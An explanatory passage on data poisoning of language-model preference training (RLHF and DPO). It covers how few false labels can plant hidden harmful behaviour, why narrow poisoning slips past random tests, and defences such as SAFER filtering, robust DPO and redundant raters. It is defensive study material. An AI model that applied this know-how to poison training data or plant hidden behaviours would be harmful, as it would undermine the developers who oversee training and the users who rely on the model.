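Seven labelled pairs are enough to teach a person's ranking of eight meals, and reversing their labels teaches the exact opposite ranking. The theory of teaching sets applies whether or not the target is what people actually want. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, use this to study data poisoning, in which an attacker adds or changes training examples to produce a particular behaviour. They look for the smallest set of added pairs that brings the trained policy within a chosen distance of the attacker's target. The attacker faces the same problem as a teacher, except that the learner also has honestly labelled data.

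*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to the theory, an attacker who can only add pairs may need many of them to mislead RLHF. Nika and colleagues' bounds depend on the amount of honest data and the target's distance from the reference policy. The further away the target is, the more DPO tends to stay near the reference under attack, compared with RLHF. Nika and colleagues also assume an attacker with advantages that a real one may lack, including full knowledge of the learning problem and the ability to find a pair of answers with any desired difference in features.

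An attacker needs far fewer false examples to change an assistant's behaviour on one kind of request than on every kind. Suppose an assistant learns from 10,000 honest labels, ten for each of 1,000 kinds of request, and follows the majority label for each kind. Eleven false labels can reverse its behaviour on one kind, though they make up 0.11% of the data. Reversing every kind would take 11,000 false labels, more than half of the data. The narrow change is also hard to notice, since a test on 500 random requests has a 61% chance of including none of the affected kind.

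Published attacks on language models have needed similarly small shares. *SAFER* (2025) cites one study in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data was enough to plant hidden harmful behaviour in models trained with DPO, and another in which reversing 0.3% of the labels manipulated the model. In a dataset of 60,000 pairs, those shares are 300 and 180 pairs. If a team of 40 contractors, about the size of InstructGPT's, shared the labelling equally, each would supply 2.5% of the labels, at least five times the share used in either attack.

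According to *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025), results from the PoisonBench benchmark show that the effect of poisoning grows with the logarithm of the poisoned share. Going from 0.1% to 0.2% would then add about as much as going from 1% to 2%, and removing half of the poisoned examples would reduce the effect less than one might hope.

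A mistaken teacher can do the same damage as a malicious one. The Qwen pairs that made Geng and colleagues' model easier to jailbreak came from a rule that was right about quality on average. A teacher's consistent misconception produces false labels that are harder to spot than random errors because they don't contradict one another.

Teacher-chosen examples are the most vulnerable to manipulation, because one party controls both the pairs and the labels, and an efficient set has no redundant labels that could expose a false one. With learner-chosen queries, a hostile rater can't choose the pairs, but each label tends to have more influence. In the example of the mistaken users, a false label on a blunt pair shifts the odds by a factor of 4, compared with 1.9 for a mild pair. A randomly selected set gives an attacker the least control and usually contains the most redundancy, which also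 makes it inefficient.

### Defences against false labels

Some defences try to find the false labels. The methods that *SAFER* surveys filter pairs with rules of thumb or use several models to identify suspicious ones. *SAFER* itself breaks a reward model's internal activity into features that people can interpret, then finds the pairs that most affect safety-related features. Developers can inspect these pairs first instead of reading the whole dataset. The same method can find the pairs whose corruption would do the most harm, and the study used it for both purposes. Filters also have limits, and the attack that reversed 0.3% of the labels got past conventional defences.

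Other defences are designed to work even when some false labels remain. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* proposes versions of DPO for datasets in which an attacker may have reversed up to a set number of labels. It was written because earlier work had paid little attention to defending fixed datasets against attacks aimed at a specific behaviour. Such methods require an estimate of how many labels an attacker could have changed, and a cautiously high estimate makes the learner slower to learn from rare but honest labels.

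Developers can also limit what any one person controls. If software assigns pairs to raters at random and three people label each pair, a single hostile rater can't outvote two honest ones who agree. This triples the cost of labelling, and developers lose the advantage of a teacher who knows which examples matter. They could keep that advantage by having experts propose pairs for others to label, as long as the others can judge them. For a rare medical question, only other experts may be able to check the expert's label, and they may have learned the same mistake.
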